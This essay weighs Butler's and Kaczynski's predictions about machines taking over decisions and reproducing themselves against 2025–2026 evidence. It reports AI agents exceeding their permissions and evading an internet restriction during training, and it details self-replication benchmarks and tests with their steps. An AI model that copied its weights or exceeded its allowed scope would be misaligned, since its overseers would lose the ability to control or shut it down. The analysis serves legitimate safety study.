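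Each step in handing decisions to machines could look sensible to whoever took it. A hospital might let software draw up the nurses' rota because the software does it better. It might then let the software order supplies, since the orders depend on the rota, and later let it choose which operations to postpone, since that depends on both. Software could end up in charge without anyone at the hospital deciding to put it there. This drift is harder to check than a takeover, which would happen on a particular date. To detect it, someone would have to count the decisions software makes over many years, and nobody does this.

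### Butler's reason for the drift

In paragraph 173, people hand over decisions only because machines' decisions bring better results. Butler had suggested another reason in *Erewhon*. His fictional scholar says that animals progress because they struggle with one another. Machines can't struggle by themselves, so they "have got man to do their struggling for them". Anyone who doesn't do his best to advance machinery falls behind his competitors, which will make him uncomfortable and may kill him.

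If this is why people delegate, disappointing results alone won't make them stop, because they can stop safely only if their rivals do too. A bank manager may prefer to review every loan application herself, but if she does, she may lose customers to a bank that uses software to decide in a minute.

The formula for selection also applies here. Suppose that firms which let software set their prices have a tenth of a market, and that each year their sales grow by a factor 1.2 times that of the other firms. They will have most of the market after 13 years, even if no firm changes how it sets prices. With a factor of 1.05, it takes 46 years. Real firms also copy successful rivals, which would shorten these times.

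The calculation only requires the software's decisions to be better for the firm. Software that finds the highest price each customer will pay may help the firm grow while leaving its customers worse off. The competition Butler described would still spread such software, so we also need to ask who gets the "better results".

Kaczynski knew about this pressure. In paragraph 195 he mocked Americans who feared that the Japanese would get ahead if the United States cut back on technology, and he called nationalism a great promoter of technology. He did not connect this pressure to machine decisions in that paragraph, though he gave competition a much larger role in a 2016 book.

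### What people hand over

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the best count so far of what people delegate to a chatbot. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product. To protect users' privacy, one Claude model filtered out plainly irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard because the scale has only four levels.

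Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. By this definition, neither deferring to an adviser nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. A sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. Since a transcript seldom reveals what someone values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. The measure closest to Kaczynski's prediction is "action distortion potential", which arises when someone hands over decisions or actions that depend on values. In a severe case, a user hands over many such decisions in different parts of life.

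In one group of conversations, users asked what to write to a romantic interest. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as how many hours to wait before replying. The users sent each message with little or no change and came back for the next one, often for 50 to 100 exchanges or more.

Severe cases were rare. Each of the three kinds of potential appeared at the severe level in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The most common, the potential for false beliefs, appeared at that level in 0.076 per cent, which would be about 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all use.

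About 270 conversations in the sample, or 0.018 per cent, showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it immediately. The true number is probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always mention it in a later message.

Kaczynski predicted that people would let machines make their decisions because the results would be better. Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings that users gave to conversations with AI. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Those in which a user had acted against her own values got one much less often, but this was almost inevitable because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify them. People evidently like being told what to do at the time, before they know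 how the advice will turn out. At least for personal decisions, this fits the outcome Kaczynski predicted better than the reason he gave.

The study also gives some evidence that moderate and severe cases became more common. Their share rose in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the trend. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain. Users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models make fewer simple mistakes, people have fewer to complain about, and personal conversations become a larger share of what they rate.

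Kaczynski would probably have cared more about the decisions this study leaves out. He worried about decisions that keep a whole system running, such as how to design a payment system, but a programmer letting Claude make those decisions would barely affect a measure of personal autonomy.

The most striking figures for such work come from Anthropic's reports about itself. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it. The company sells Claude, so it benefits from reporting large numbers.

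Writing code is different from deciding what the code should do, so the 80 per cent figure is weak evidence of delegation. The 26 per cent figure is closer to what Kaczynski meant. If it is roughly right, decisions at one important company are passing to machines fast. But it doesn't show whether Claude decides better than the researchers or is only quicker and cheaper, and under the scoring rule Kaczynski gets full credit only if Claude decides better.

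### When nobody can follow the decisions

People can stop understanding a system while still officially checking everything it does. Suppose a team of programmers makes 100 changes to its software each week and reviews each one for half an hour, which takes 50 hours. With AI agents, the team makes 400 changes, which would take 200 hours to review at the same rate. If it still has only 50 hours, each change gets seven and a half minutes. The team could hire more reviewers or make fewer changes, but a rival that does neither will release its software sooner. The team could also have another model review the changes, but then the programmers would understand the software even less.

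That would be the beginning of Kaczynski's second step. His conclusion, that the machines are then in effective control, doesn't follow from complexity alone. People control many things they don't understand. A patient who can't judge a surgeon's technique still has some control, because she can look up how many of his patients survived, get a second opinion or refuse the operation.

People would lose this sort of control over machine decisions if they could no longer judge the results or had no alternative to the machine. Results are hard to judge when they take decades to appear, as with a change to a school curriculum, or when the machine that makes the decisions also reports how well they went. It is easy to judge whether a bridge stands up or a program passes an independent test. It isn't clear how many important decisions have results that are hard to judge, so this step remains the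 least tested of the three.

### The cost of switching off

The final step depends on how much harm switching a machine off would do. Sensible people switch it off only when leaving it running is likely to do more harm. As people lose the skills to manage without the machine, and employers dismiss the workers who had them, switching it off becomes more harmful, so people will put up with more harm from the machine before they do it. "Suicide" is the extreme case, in which switching the machine off would be so harmful that nothing the machine does could justify it.

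Frontier developers are still far from that extreme, as several decisions in 2026 showed. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that for two weeks over the summer it had stopped some of the training that prepares its models for release, and that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access, the company announced a much wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks in August. Several of these decisions followed incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permissions,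 and an account based on drift leaves such incidents out.

These decisions show that developers can still stop, but they are an easy test of Kaczynski's claim. Stopping a training run may cost the company a lot of money, but no one outside the company depends on the run or on a model that was never released. It would be harder to withdraw a model for months if hospitals and banks used it every day.

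Competition can make it hard to stop developing a machine even before anyone depends on it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to Butler's reasoning, since the company had made its restraint depend on its rivals' progress. The change removed a promise to pause when pausing would most hurt Anthropic's competitive position, but it did not rule out pausing, and the company paused some training six months later.

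### An argument from what institutions need

A more careful argument for drift appeared thirty years after Kaczynski's. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could permanently lose their influence over the world through small improvements in AI, with no sudden jump in ability and no AI trying to take power. (Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the study of Claude conversations, so the theory and the measurements aren't fully independent.)

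Their first premise is that economies, states and cultures now give people a fair amount of what they want, but that nothing about these systems guarantees it. Few would dispute this, since many states and markets have served people badly.

The next premise explains why these systems work as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and thinking, which creates an incentive to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think most of us underestimate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. States have needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. A government that wanted skilled workers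 and a motivated army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him.

According to this argument, both kinds of influence weaken if AI does the work. A strike doesn't threaten an employer who can replace the strikers with software, and people without wages have less to spend. Replacing soldiers with an automated force may also remove anyone who would refuse to fire on a crowd.

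AI could help institutions that already profit from doing harm to do more of it. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing laws and customs to protect its sales. A company with a similar product and far better tools of persuasion could presumably exert that influence faster.

Kulveit and colleagues also think that trouble in one system spreads to others. Companies can use profits from AI to lobby governments for laws that could bring them more profits. Fixing a problem in one system can also shift it to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer need jobs, but they then rely on the government without it needing them in return.

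In the milder version of the conclusion, people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but have little say over what the economy produces or what the state does. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, which could end in human extinction.

Kaczynski described people coming to need machines, and the main idea Kulveit and colleagues add is that institutions can also stop needing people. An employee who needs her job still has some bargaining power if her employer needs her too. Once the employer doesn't, her own dependence matters much more. Kulveit and colleagues also don't need Kaczynski's starting assumption that machines do everything better than people, because the process can begin in one industry or government office while people still do most other work.

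"Gradual Disempowerment" gives the same reason as Butler for expecting decisions to keep passing to machines. It predicts that decision-makers will come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." A firm that insists on close human oversight, for example, would lose business to one that lets AI decide. Firms and workers may also stop investing in a skill they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

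Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments that don't need their people treat them worse, and cite states that live on oil revenue as evidence. These states rely less on taxes and can use the oil money to keep the army and the wealthy loyal. Norway doesn't fit this pattern well, because it was a democracy before it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one. Good institutions can evidently survive a large income that citizens don't earn, if the institutions come first. But Norway still needs Norwegian teachers, soldiers and civil servants, so it tests only the part of the argument about taxes.

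Pensioners are another awkward case. Most states get little work from them but still treat them well, largely because they vote. This suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But that protection may also depend on the officials who count the votes and the police who would have to enforce an unfair result, and they are people of working age with parents of their own.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest modest remedies, including tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect that companies will look for ways around the limits and that countries adopting them alone will fall behind. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

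### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, questioned whether handing over decisions is bad at all. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argued that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI (AI that reliably does what it is supposed to) could be a grave mistake. If machines decide better, as Kaczynski assumed, people may end up with more effective control over their situation. Davidson also asked why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged, whereas they may not see the danger of a violent takeover or a coup until it is too late. He guessed that gradual disempowerment was a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

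Whether a handover helps people depends on whom the AI obeys. An AI in a tax office could serve the office faithfully without serving the public. Defenders of the gradual argument cite the British crown to show that a ruler can keep formal authority after losing real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. Critics reply that English kings did not lose power gradually. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what could happen to them. If that is the right comparison, humans would lose control in an open fight that people would notice.

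Another objection is that people will own the machines. The interviewer Rob Wiblin asked Duvenaud in what sense people would have lost income if they own and operate all the AI systems and so collect the profits. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked how the shareholders would lose their money. He also imagined a society in which people starve while the economy builds gold statues for AI gods, and asked what would prevent a politician from winning an election by promising to end this.

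One answer is that ownership depends on courts and police, so people who live on dividends or a pension need the state's protection more than people who can earn a wage, and may go hungry without it. Duvenaud answered that competition would push people into a race to the bottom even if everyone had a perfectly loyal personal AI. Neither answer fully deals with the gold statues. That outcome would require voters to lose their influence before they noticed that anything was wrong. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that could cause this, but they don't explain in detail how it would happen.

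A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* proposed avoiding the problem by designing AI to act as a part of its user instead of as a separate agent. He compared this kind of AI to prosthetic legs, and AI agents to a sedan chair that other people carry. The proposal would turn Butler's limb theory of 1865 into an engineering project. The commenter admitted that it was still only a concept, and even if it worked, it wouldn't help people who couldn't get such an AI or whose employer preferred AI agents.

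Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that such arguments leave out society's reaction. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues count the feedback that worsens the danger but ignore the feedback that would limit it, such as protest, regulation and organised refusal. He borrows an image from Alex Roland, a historian of war and technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also act on their expectations. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Fear of AI could similarly cause an upheaval before the technology itself could. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a "social singularity".

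The pauses of 2026 partly support him, because developers slowed down in response to warning signs. One of his main historical examples is less reassuring. Weapons went from muzzle-loading guns to nuclear bombs in about a century, and governments took nearly every step along the way. Kulveit and colleagues also considered whether people would notice and coordinate. They expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would weaken resistance as it became more necessary.

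All of these disputes depend on whether votes and property rights will keep their force when nobody needs the work of the people who hold them. Norway and the pensioners are reasons to think they can, but these are small exceptions in societies that still need human labour, so they are weak evidence about a society that doesn't.

### Shepherds and livestock

Many of the critics think AI is more likely to concentrate power in a few people than to cause everyone to lose it. Kaczynski considered this possibility in paragraph 174. An ordinary man might control his own car or computer, but a "tiny elite" would control the large systems, as he thought it already did in 1995. In the future he described, the elite would have better techniques for controlling everyone else and would no longer need their work.

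He imagined three sorts of elite. A ruthless one might kill everyone else. A humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would act as good shepherds, making sure that everyone had enough food, a wholesome hobby and treatment for any dissatisfaction. He thought the people in their care might be happy but would not be free, and he compared them to domestic animals.

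So far, events fit this branch better than the drift in paragraph 173. The managers of OpenAI and Anthropic decided to pause training, and the machines stopped. The public had no vote on this, or on the decision by Anthropic's managers to weaken the company's pledge.

Kaczynski presented the two branches as alternatives, but one could lead to the other. Members of an elite compete with each other, and an executive who insisted on understanding every decision could lose to one who let the machines make the decisions. Shareholders already own companies whose daily business they know almost nothing about. That arrangement mostly works for them because managers need their approval and the results are fairly easy to check. If neither were still true, the owners would be as dependent on the machines' decisions as everyone else in paragraph 173.

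Butler made the comparison with domestic animals long before Kaczynski's essay. In an 1863 letter, he predicted that man would become to the machines what the horse and the dog are to man. He thought people would probably be better off tame than wild. He wrote that people treat their animals kindly on the whole, and that eating meat has added far more to the animals' happiness than it has taken away, though he can hardly have meant the claim about meat seriously.

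Butler also saw reason to expect the machines to be kind, because their existence would be "as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals." They would need people to feed and repair them, help with the birth of new ones and dispose of the dead. He compares people to working animals, whose owners look after them because they are useful. In Kaczynski's account people are closer to pets, since the elite has no use for them and keeps them alive out of kindness or habit. Kulveit and colleagues compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed by a system they can neither understand nor influence.

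Horses show how much the versions can differ. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars had taken over their work. Breeders produced fewer because fewer people needed them, not out of any hostility to horses, and many of those that remained were kept for pleasure. Butler's argument that machines would treat people kindly would fail in the same way if machines learned to feed, repair and reproduce themselves.

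## Whether machines can reproduce themselves

In an 1863 letter, Butler wrote that machines would depend on man "for even the continuance of their species" until they developed reproductive organs. He thought this possible because people would benefit from such organs and so help develop them. In its strong form, the prediction is that machines will one day build complete copies of themselves without people.

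Only the prediction that a machine could make a complete copy of itself was risky. Factories in 1863 already used machines to make parts for other machines, so a reader who knew any engineering would hardly have doubted that machines could help to make machines. As Taylor and Dorin point out, Benjamin Disraeli, a future prime minister, had marvelled at "machines making machines" in a passage about industrial Manchester in his 1844 novel *Coningsby*.

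### The clover and the bee

In *Erewhon*, nine years later, Butler proposed a much weaker standard. His fictional scholar argues that a machine has a reproductive system if other machines systematically produce it, and that this is true of nearly every machine. To the objection that people make the machines do it, he answers that red clover can't set seed unless a bumblebee pollinates it, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. He counts the bee as part of the clover's reproductive system and argues that people can be part of the machines' system in the same way.

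The scholar also answers the objection that machines don't make their own kind, since no thimble ever made a thimble. He replies that a butterfly doesn't directly produce a butterfly either, because its egg first becomes a caterpillar, and that most ants leave breeding to a few members of the colony. He thinks a steam engine is more like "a city or society" than a single thing, because specialised machines breed each part and others put the parts together.

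Butler's example fits Canterbury, the province where he had kept sheep. Settlers there sowed red clover, but it set so little seed that farmers had to keep importing more. In 1885 a local society released English bumblebees, and the clover began to seed properly. Until then, the clover was much like a machine whose makers live overseas, because it lacked the bees it needed to reproduce.

This definition is too broad, because it implies that bricks and teapots also have a reproductive system. Clover makes its own leaves, roots and seeds from soil, air and sunlight, and needs the bee only to carry pollen, whereas a steam engine contributes almost nothing to making the next one. Butler's argument shows that needing help doesn't rule out reproduction, but it doesn't establish how much help something can need and still count as reproducing itself.

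### Von Neumann's design

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to copy itself. To build a copy, the machine needs a description of itself, which seems to make copying impossible. If the description is part of the machine, a complete description has to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's solution has three working parts and a tape. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the subject, labels them A, B and C, and writes f(X) for a tape that describes a machine X. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* sets out the process roughly as follows:

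1. The machine consists of a constructor A, which can build anything a tape describes, a copier B, which duplicates tapes, and a controller C. It carries the tape f(A + B + C).
2. The controller starts the copier, which makes a second tape without interpreting it.
3. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the tape and builds a new A, B and C.
4. The constructor attaches the second tape to the new machine, which is now a complete copy of the old one.

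The endless regress disappears because the tape describes only the machine, not itself, and the copier duplicates the tape. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, calls this double use of the tape the fundamental aspect of the design. Cells turned out to use DNA, whose structure biologists worked out only in 1953, in the same two ways. One set of molecules reads the genes to make proteins, and another copies the DNA without interpreting it.

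Von Neumann could have found a simpler way to make a machine copy itself, but according to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he wanted a machine whose descendants could evolve. Suppose the machine carries an extra tool, D, described on the same tape as its other parts. If the copier makes a mistake in D's description, the offspring's tape will contain the mistake, and the offspring's own descendants will have the altered tool. They can still reproduce because the mistake doesn't affect A, B and C, the parts that carry out reproduction. Lewontin's conditions of variation and heredity then hold, and selection can begin if some versions of D lead to more copies than others.

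Von Neumann also designed a version that is a pattern on a grid of cells, which a computer can simulate. Umberto Pesavento later programmed one and described it in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. The simulation shows that the logic works, but the machine doesn't have to gather material, because it can turn an empty cell into part of itself by changing the cell's state. The physical version has a similar advantage because it works in a stockroom full of ready-made parts, and both designs leave out where the parts come from.

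### Closure

NASA took up that question in a summer 1980 study, later published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The team imagined landing a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes on the moon, where it would use lunar soil and sunlight to build a second factory in about a year. They considered closure separately for materials, energy and information. They expected the factory to make more than nine-tenths of what it needed and to import parts that were light but hard to make, such as electronic components.

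Even when a machine can make more than nine-tenths of its own parts, the parts it can't make can limit how fast the machines multiply. Suppose a machine has 1,000 kinds of part and can make 990 of them, so its closure is 99 per cent by kinds of part. Given the other ten, it can build a copy of itself in a month. If an outside supplier makes kits of those ten parts to order, but no more than 50 a month, then no more than 50 copies can be built each month, however many machines there are.

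| Months | Machines with full closure | Machines with 99 per cent closure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 364 |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 964 |

The populations are identical for the first six months, because demand for kits is below 50 a month. In the seventh month, 64 machines need 64 kits but receive only 50. After that, the population with the limited supply grows by 50 a month, however many machines it has. In general, if the supplier can deliver s kits a month, the number of machines after t months can't exceed the starting number plus st, so long-run growth is at most linear.

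Raising closure to 99.9 per cent wouldn't change the table if the one remaining part were still limited to 50 a month. Continued growth depends on how fast the supply of the scarcest outside part can grow. If the supplier doubled its output every month, the machines could go on doubling. Early exponential growth is weak evidence that the doubling will last, since the two columns look the same until the limit takes effect.

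### What physical machines have copied

The best-known practical attempt is RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005. In *John von Neumann and the Universal Constructor*, published on the project's website, Bowyer (2006) credited von Neumann with the idea of a self-copying manufacturing machine. In 2008 a RepRap printed the plastic parts for a second one, which were roughly half of its parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. The first printer did not make the motors, circuit boards, metal rods or the plastic it printed with, and people assembled the second.

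Bowyer knew that and designed for it. He compared people to insects that pollinate flowers. Insects get nectar from flowers, and owners would get useful objects from the printer, which would give them a reason to print parts for another one. Butler had made the same comparison with bees and clover, and Bowyer used it as an engineering plan. The plan worked quite well, since RepRap's published designs helped start the market for cheap 3D printers, though ordinary factories made most of those printers.

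In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues reported that "xenobots", living clumps of about 3,000 frog cells that swim by beating tiny hairs, could make more of themselves. When the researchers put about a dozen in a dish of loose frog cells, the xenobots pushed some of the cells into piles, and the larger piles grew hairs and began to swim. The process normally stopped after a generation or two. A computer search for better shapes found one like Pac-Man, whose open mouth gathers more cells, and this shape extended the process to as many as four generations.

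Researchers took cells from frog embryos and supplied fresh ones for each generation, so the xenobots, like von Neumann's machine, assembled their offspring from parts they had not made. The Pac-Man-shaped xenobots still produced round offspring, so the improvement didn't pass to the next generation, and the population could not evolve even with a steady supply of cells.

In 2025, Philippe Martin Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University demonstrated "robot metabolism". Their robots consist of bars that can lengthen and shorten, with magnets at the ends. The bars can crawl, join into triangles and pyramids, and pick up other bars. One pyramid added a bar as a walking stick and moved downhill more than 66 per cent faster. This is growth and repair more than reproduction, because the robots reused finished bars, each with a motor and batteries, that people had made.

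Ordinary factories have gone further than any of these experiments, at least in output. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has used robots to assemble other robots for decades, and parts of its factories can run for weeks with nobody on the floor. The American humanoid robot makers Figure and Apptronik announced in early 2025 that their robots would help build more of the same model. In both cases the robots do only the final assembly, and the motors, batteries, bearings and chips come from elsewhere.

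None of these systems supplies most of what it needs to copy itself, so none meets the standard set for the 1863 prediction. RepRap comes closest on materials if one counts parts, but by that measure a plastic bracket counts as much as a microprocessor.

### Where closure fails

All of these machines except the xenobots need chips, and no machine is close to making its own. The most advanced chips come mostly from one company, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints their finest patterns with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Each of these contains more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors that Zeiss polishes in Germany to within a fraction of a nanometre. ASML's machines also contain chips, so the industry needs existing chips to make new ones.

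Even the chip industry as a whole does not reproduce itself unaided. It buys electricity, chemicals, steel, lorries and the work of people whom others had to feed and teach. The smallest system known to make an advanced chip from raw materials is close to the whole world economy, including several billion people, and so is far larger than the city to which Butler compared a machine.

AI could shorten this chain, perhaps by designing chips that need less exotic equipment or by running factories with fewer people. But as the example of the ten missing parts shows, these changes wouldn't affect the rate of growth unless they extended to the scarcest part.

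### Joy's warning

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the best-known modern warning about self-replicating machines in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. He quoted Kaczynski's passage on handing decisions to machines, which he had read in a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil without at first realising who wrote it. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but thought the passage deserved an answer.

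Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology posed a danger that earlier weapons did not, because they could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but one bot can become many. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. His predictions were unusually easy to check because he gave dates. He thought the breakthrough needed to make assemblers, devices that build objects molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years. He expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030, and thought it would then be a small step to robots that made evolved copies of themselves.

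The 20 years ended in 2020 without a general-purpose assembler. The date for robots hasn't passed, but so far Joy seems to have misjudged which part would be hard. Machines can now write software and hold a conversation, but they still can't make their own ball bearings. He also wrote that the new technologies would not need large facilities or rare raw materials. Nearly the opposite has been true of AI, although a model trained in a huge data centre may run on modest equipment afterwards. His concern about engineered organisms was better founded, because organisms already reproduce without being engineered to.

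Joy worried much less about self-copying software. At worst, he wrote, it would disable a machine or take down a network. In 2017 NotPetya, a program that spread itself between computers, stopped work at container terminals around the world, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Another such program, WannaCry, led English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The software he dismissed as a nuisance caused serious damage before the kinds of replication he feared more. Joy still deserves credit for giving dates that could prove him wrong and for seeing that replication makes any accident harder to contain.

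### Copying a model

Programs that copy themselves have existed for a long time, and researchers in artificial life have bred them. A worm like NotPetya is a small file that runs on almost any office computer. A language model's weights are also a file, but a copy of them is harder to run.

A model with 30 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 30 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card or an expensive laptop. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte and needs several specialised processors. Someone has to pay for the hardware and the electricity. To copy itself, the model also needs access to its own file, which frontier developers mostly keep on guarded computers.

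In von Neumann's terms, a language model's weights are a tape that is easy to copy and that computers can run, but running it does not build another computer. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", the robots lack the instructions instead. As Taylor and Dorin describe it, robots do most of the work in the factory that makes them, but people keep the formula for the living material in a safe. When the robots revolt, that document is the only thing the besieged humans have to bargain with.

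A model could still spread by using computers that already exist, as a virus uses the machinery of a cell. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for this ability. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining computing power and money, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy on a new computer, and keeping that copy running. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the groups, and in nine at the hardest setting. Models did well at renting computers from cloud companies, but badly at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat.

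Later results were higher. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives success rates on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. They were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing a copy and keeping access to it.

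A model with a 60 per cent success rate on separate tasks could have a much lower chance of replicating, because it would have to complete every step. If replication took five steps and the model managed each one 60 per cent of the time, it would complete all five in about 8 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent a step, it would do so in 59 per cent. A model that can retry a failed step would do better, and one whose failures alert a security team would do worse. Steady progress on the separate steps could therefore produce a rather sudden improvement in the overall success rate.

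AISI cautions that its tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and that models would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without being noticed. The tests also measure what models can do when asked, although the report defines self-replication as copying that nobody explicitly asked for. AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

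Some claims that models have replicated are based on much easier tasks. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that two models with published weights had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves, one of them in nine trials out of ten. But each model copied itself onto the computer it was already running on, where it had free use of the files.

In 2026 Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, instructed several models to copy themselves to other computers on a test network, and some did, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. The researchers had deliberately left weaknesses in the network. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who took no part in the study, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also thought a company would notice a model copying itself, since each copy would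 send 100 gigabytes through the company's network.

O'Reilly's point about size would matter less if small models were enough. Anthropic tested this and published its results in October 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the steps separately but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some of the security removed. Anthropic warned that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. It expected such systems to spread slowly, using poorly secured equipment, and to be hard to shut down because there would be no central switch.

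The forecast extends a trend by less than three months, so it is easy to check. It assumes that small models will keep improving at the same pace and that real networks resemble the simplified ones. The second assumption is more doubtful. Anthropic keeps its weights private and competes with developers who publish theirs, so a warning about small models that anyone can run serves its commercial interests. That is a reason to want the tests repeated independently, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

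As of mid-October 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a model has copied its own weights to outside computers and survived there without human help. O'Reilly told *The Guardian* in May that, as far as he knew, even the copying had not happened outside a laboratory. A well-hidden copy could have escaped notice, but it would be using somebody's hardware and electricity.

Surviving is also harder than copying once. Suppose each copy starts a new one every ten days on average, and the owners of the computers find and delete a copy after eight days on average. Each copy then leaves 0.8 successors, and a population of 1,000 falls to about 107 after ten generations. If the owners take twelve days, each copy leaves 1.2 successors, and 1,000 grows to about 6,200. A modest improvement in security could therefore be enough to make such a population die out. In Anthropic's tests, the researchers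 had removed some of that security, so the results are weak evidence of whether real copies would multiply or die out.

Even a model that passed this test would only partly fulfil Butler's prediction of 1863. It would supply all its own instructions and perhaps earn or steal the resources it needed to run, but it would do nothing to operate the factories that made its computers. The number of copies could double quickly while there were unguarded computers to occupy. After that, growth would depend on how many new computers people built. Better software could raise the limit somewhat, because halving the computation each copy needs would let twice as many run on the same chips.

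### Data centres

Companies install most copies of language models in data centres, rather than the models spreading themselves like worms, and they build more data centres to meet customer demand. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* put the four largest operators' spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at more than $650 billion. Another article from the same outlet put the total capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for the year, as of their first-quarter results, at about $725 billion, up 77 per cent on 2025.

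Butler's 1872 definition fits the way data centres are built very well. Machines make nearly all the parts, other machines assemble many of them, and people arrange the process because they expect to profit from it. The specialised breeders are easy to identify, since one company makes the memory, another the processors, and others the transformers and the cooling equipment.

Machines have also taken over more of the work on the instructions. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that the company's May 2025 model made the code about three times as fast, and an unreleased April 2026 model about 52 times. These figures are Anthropic's own and unaudited. They also cover only one task, so they don't mean that the company develops models 52 times as fast. But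 if they are even roughly right, people's share of the software work in producing the next model is shrinking quickly.

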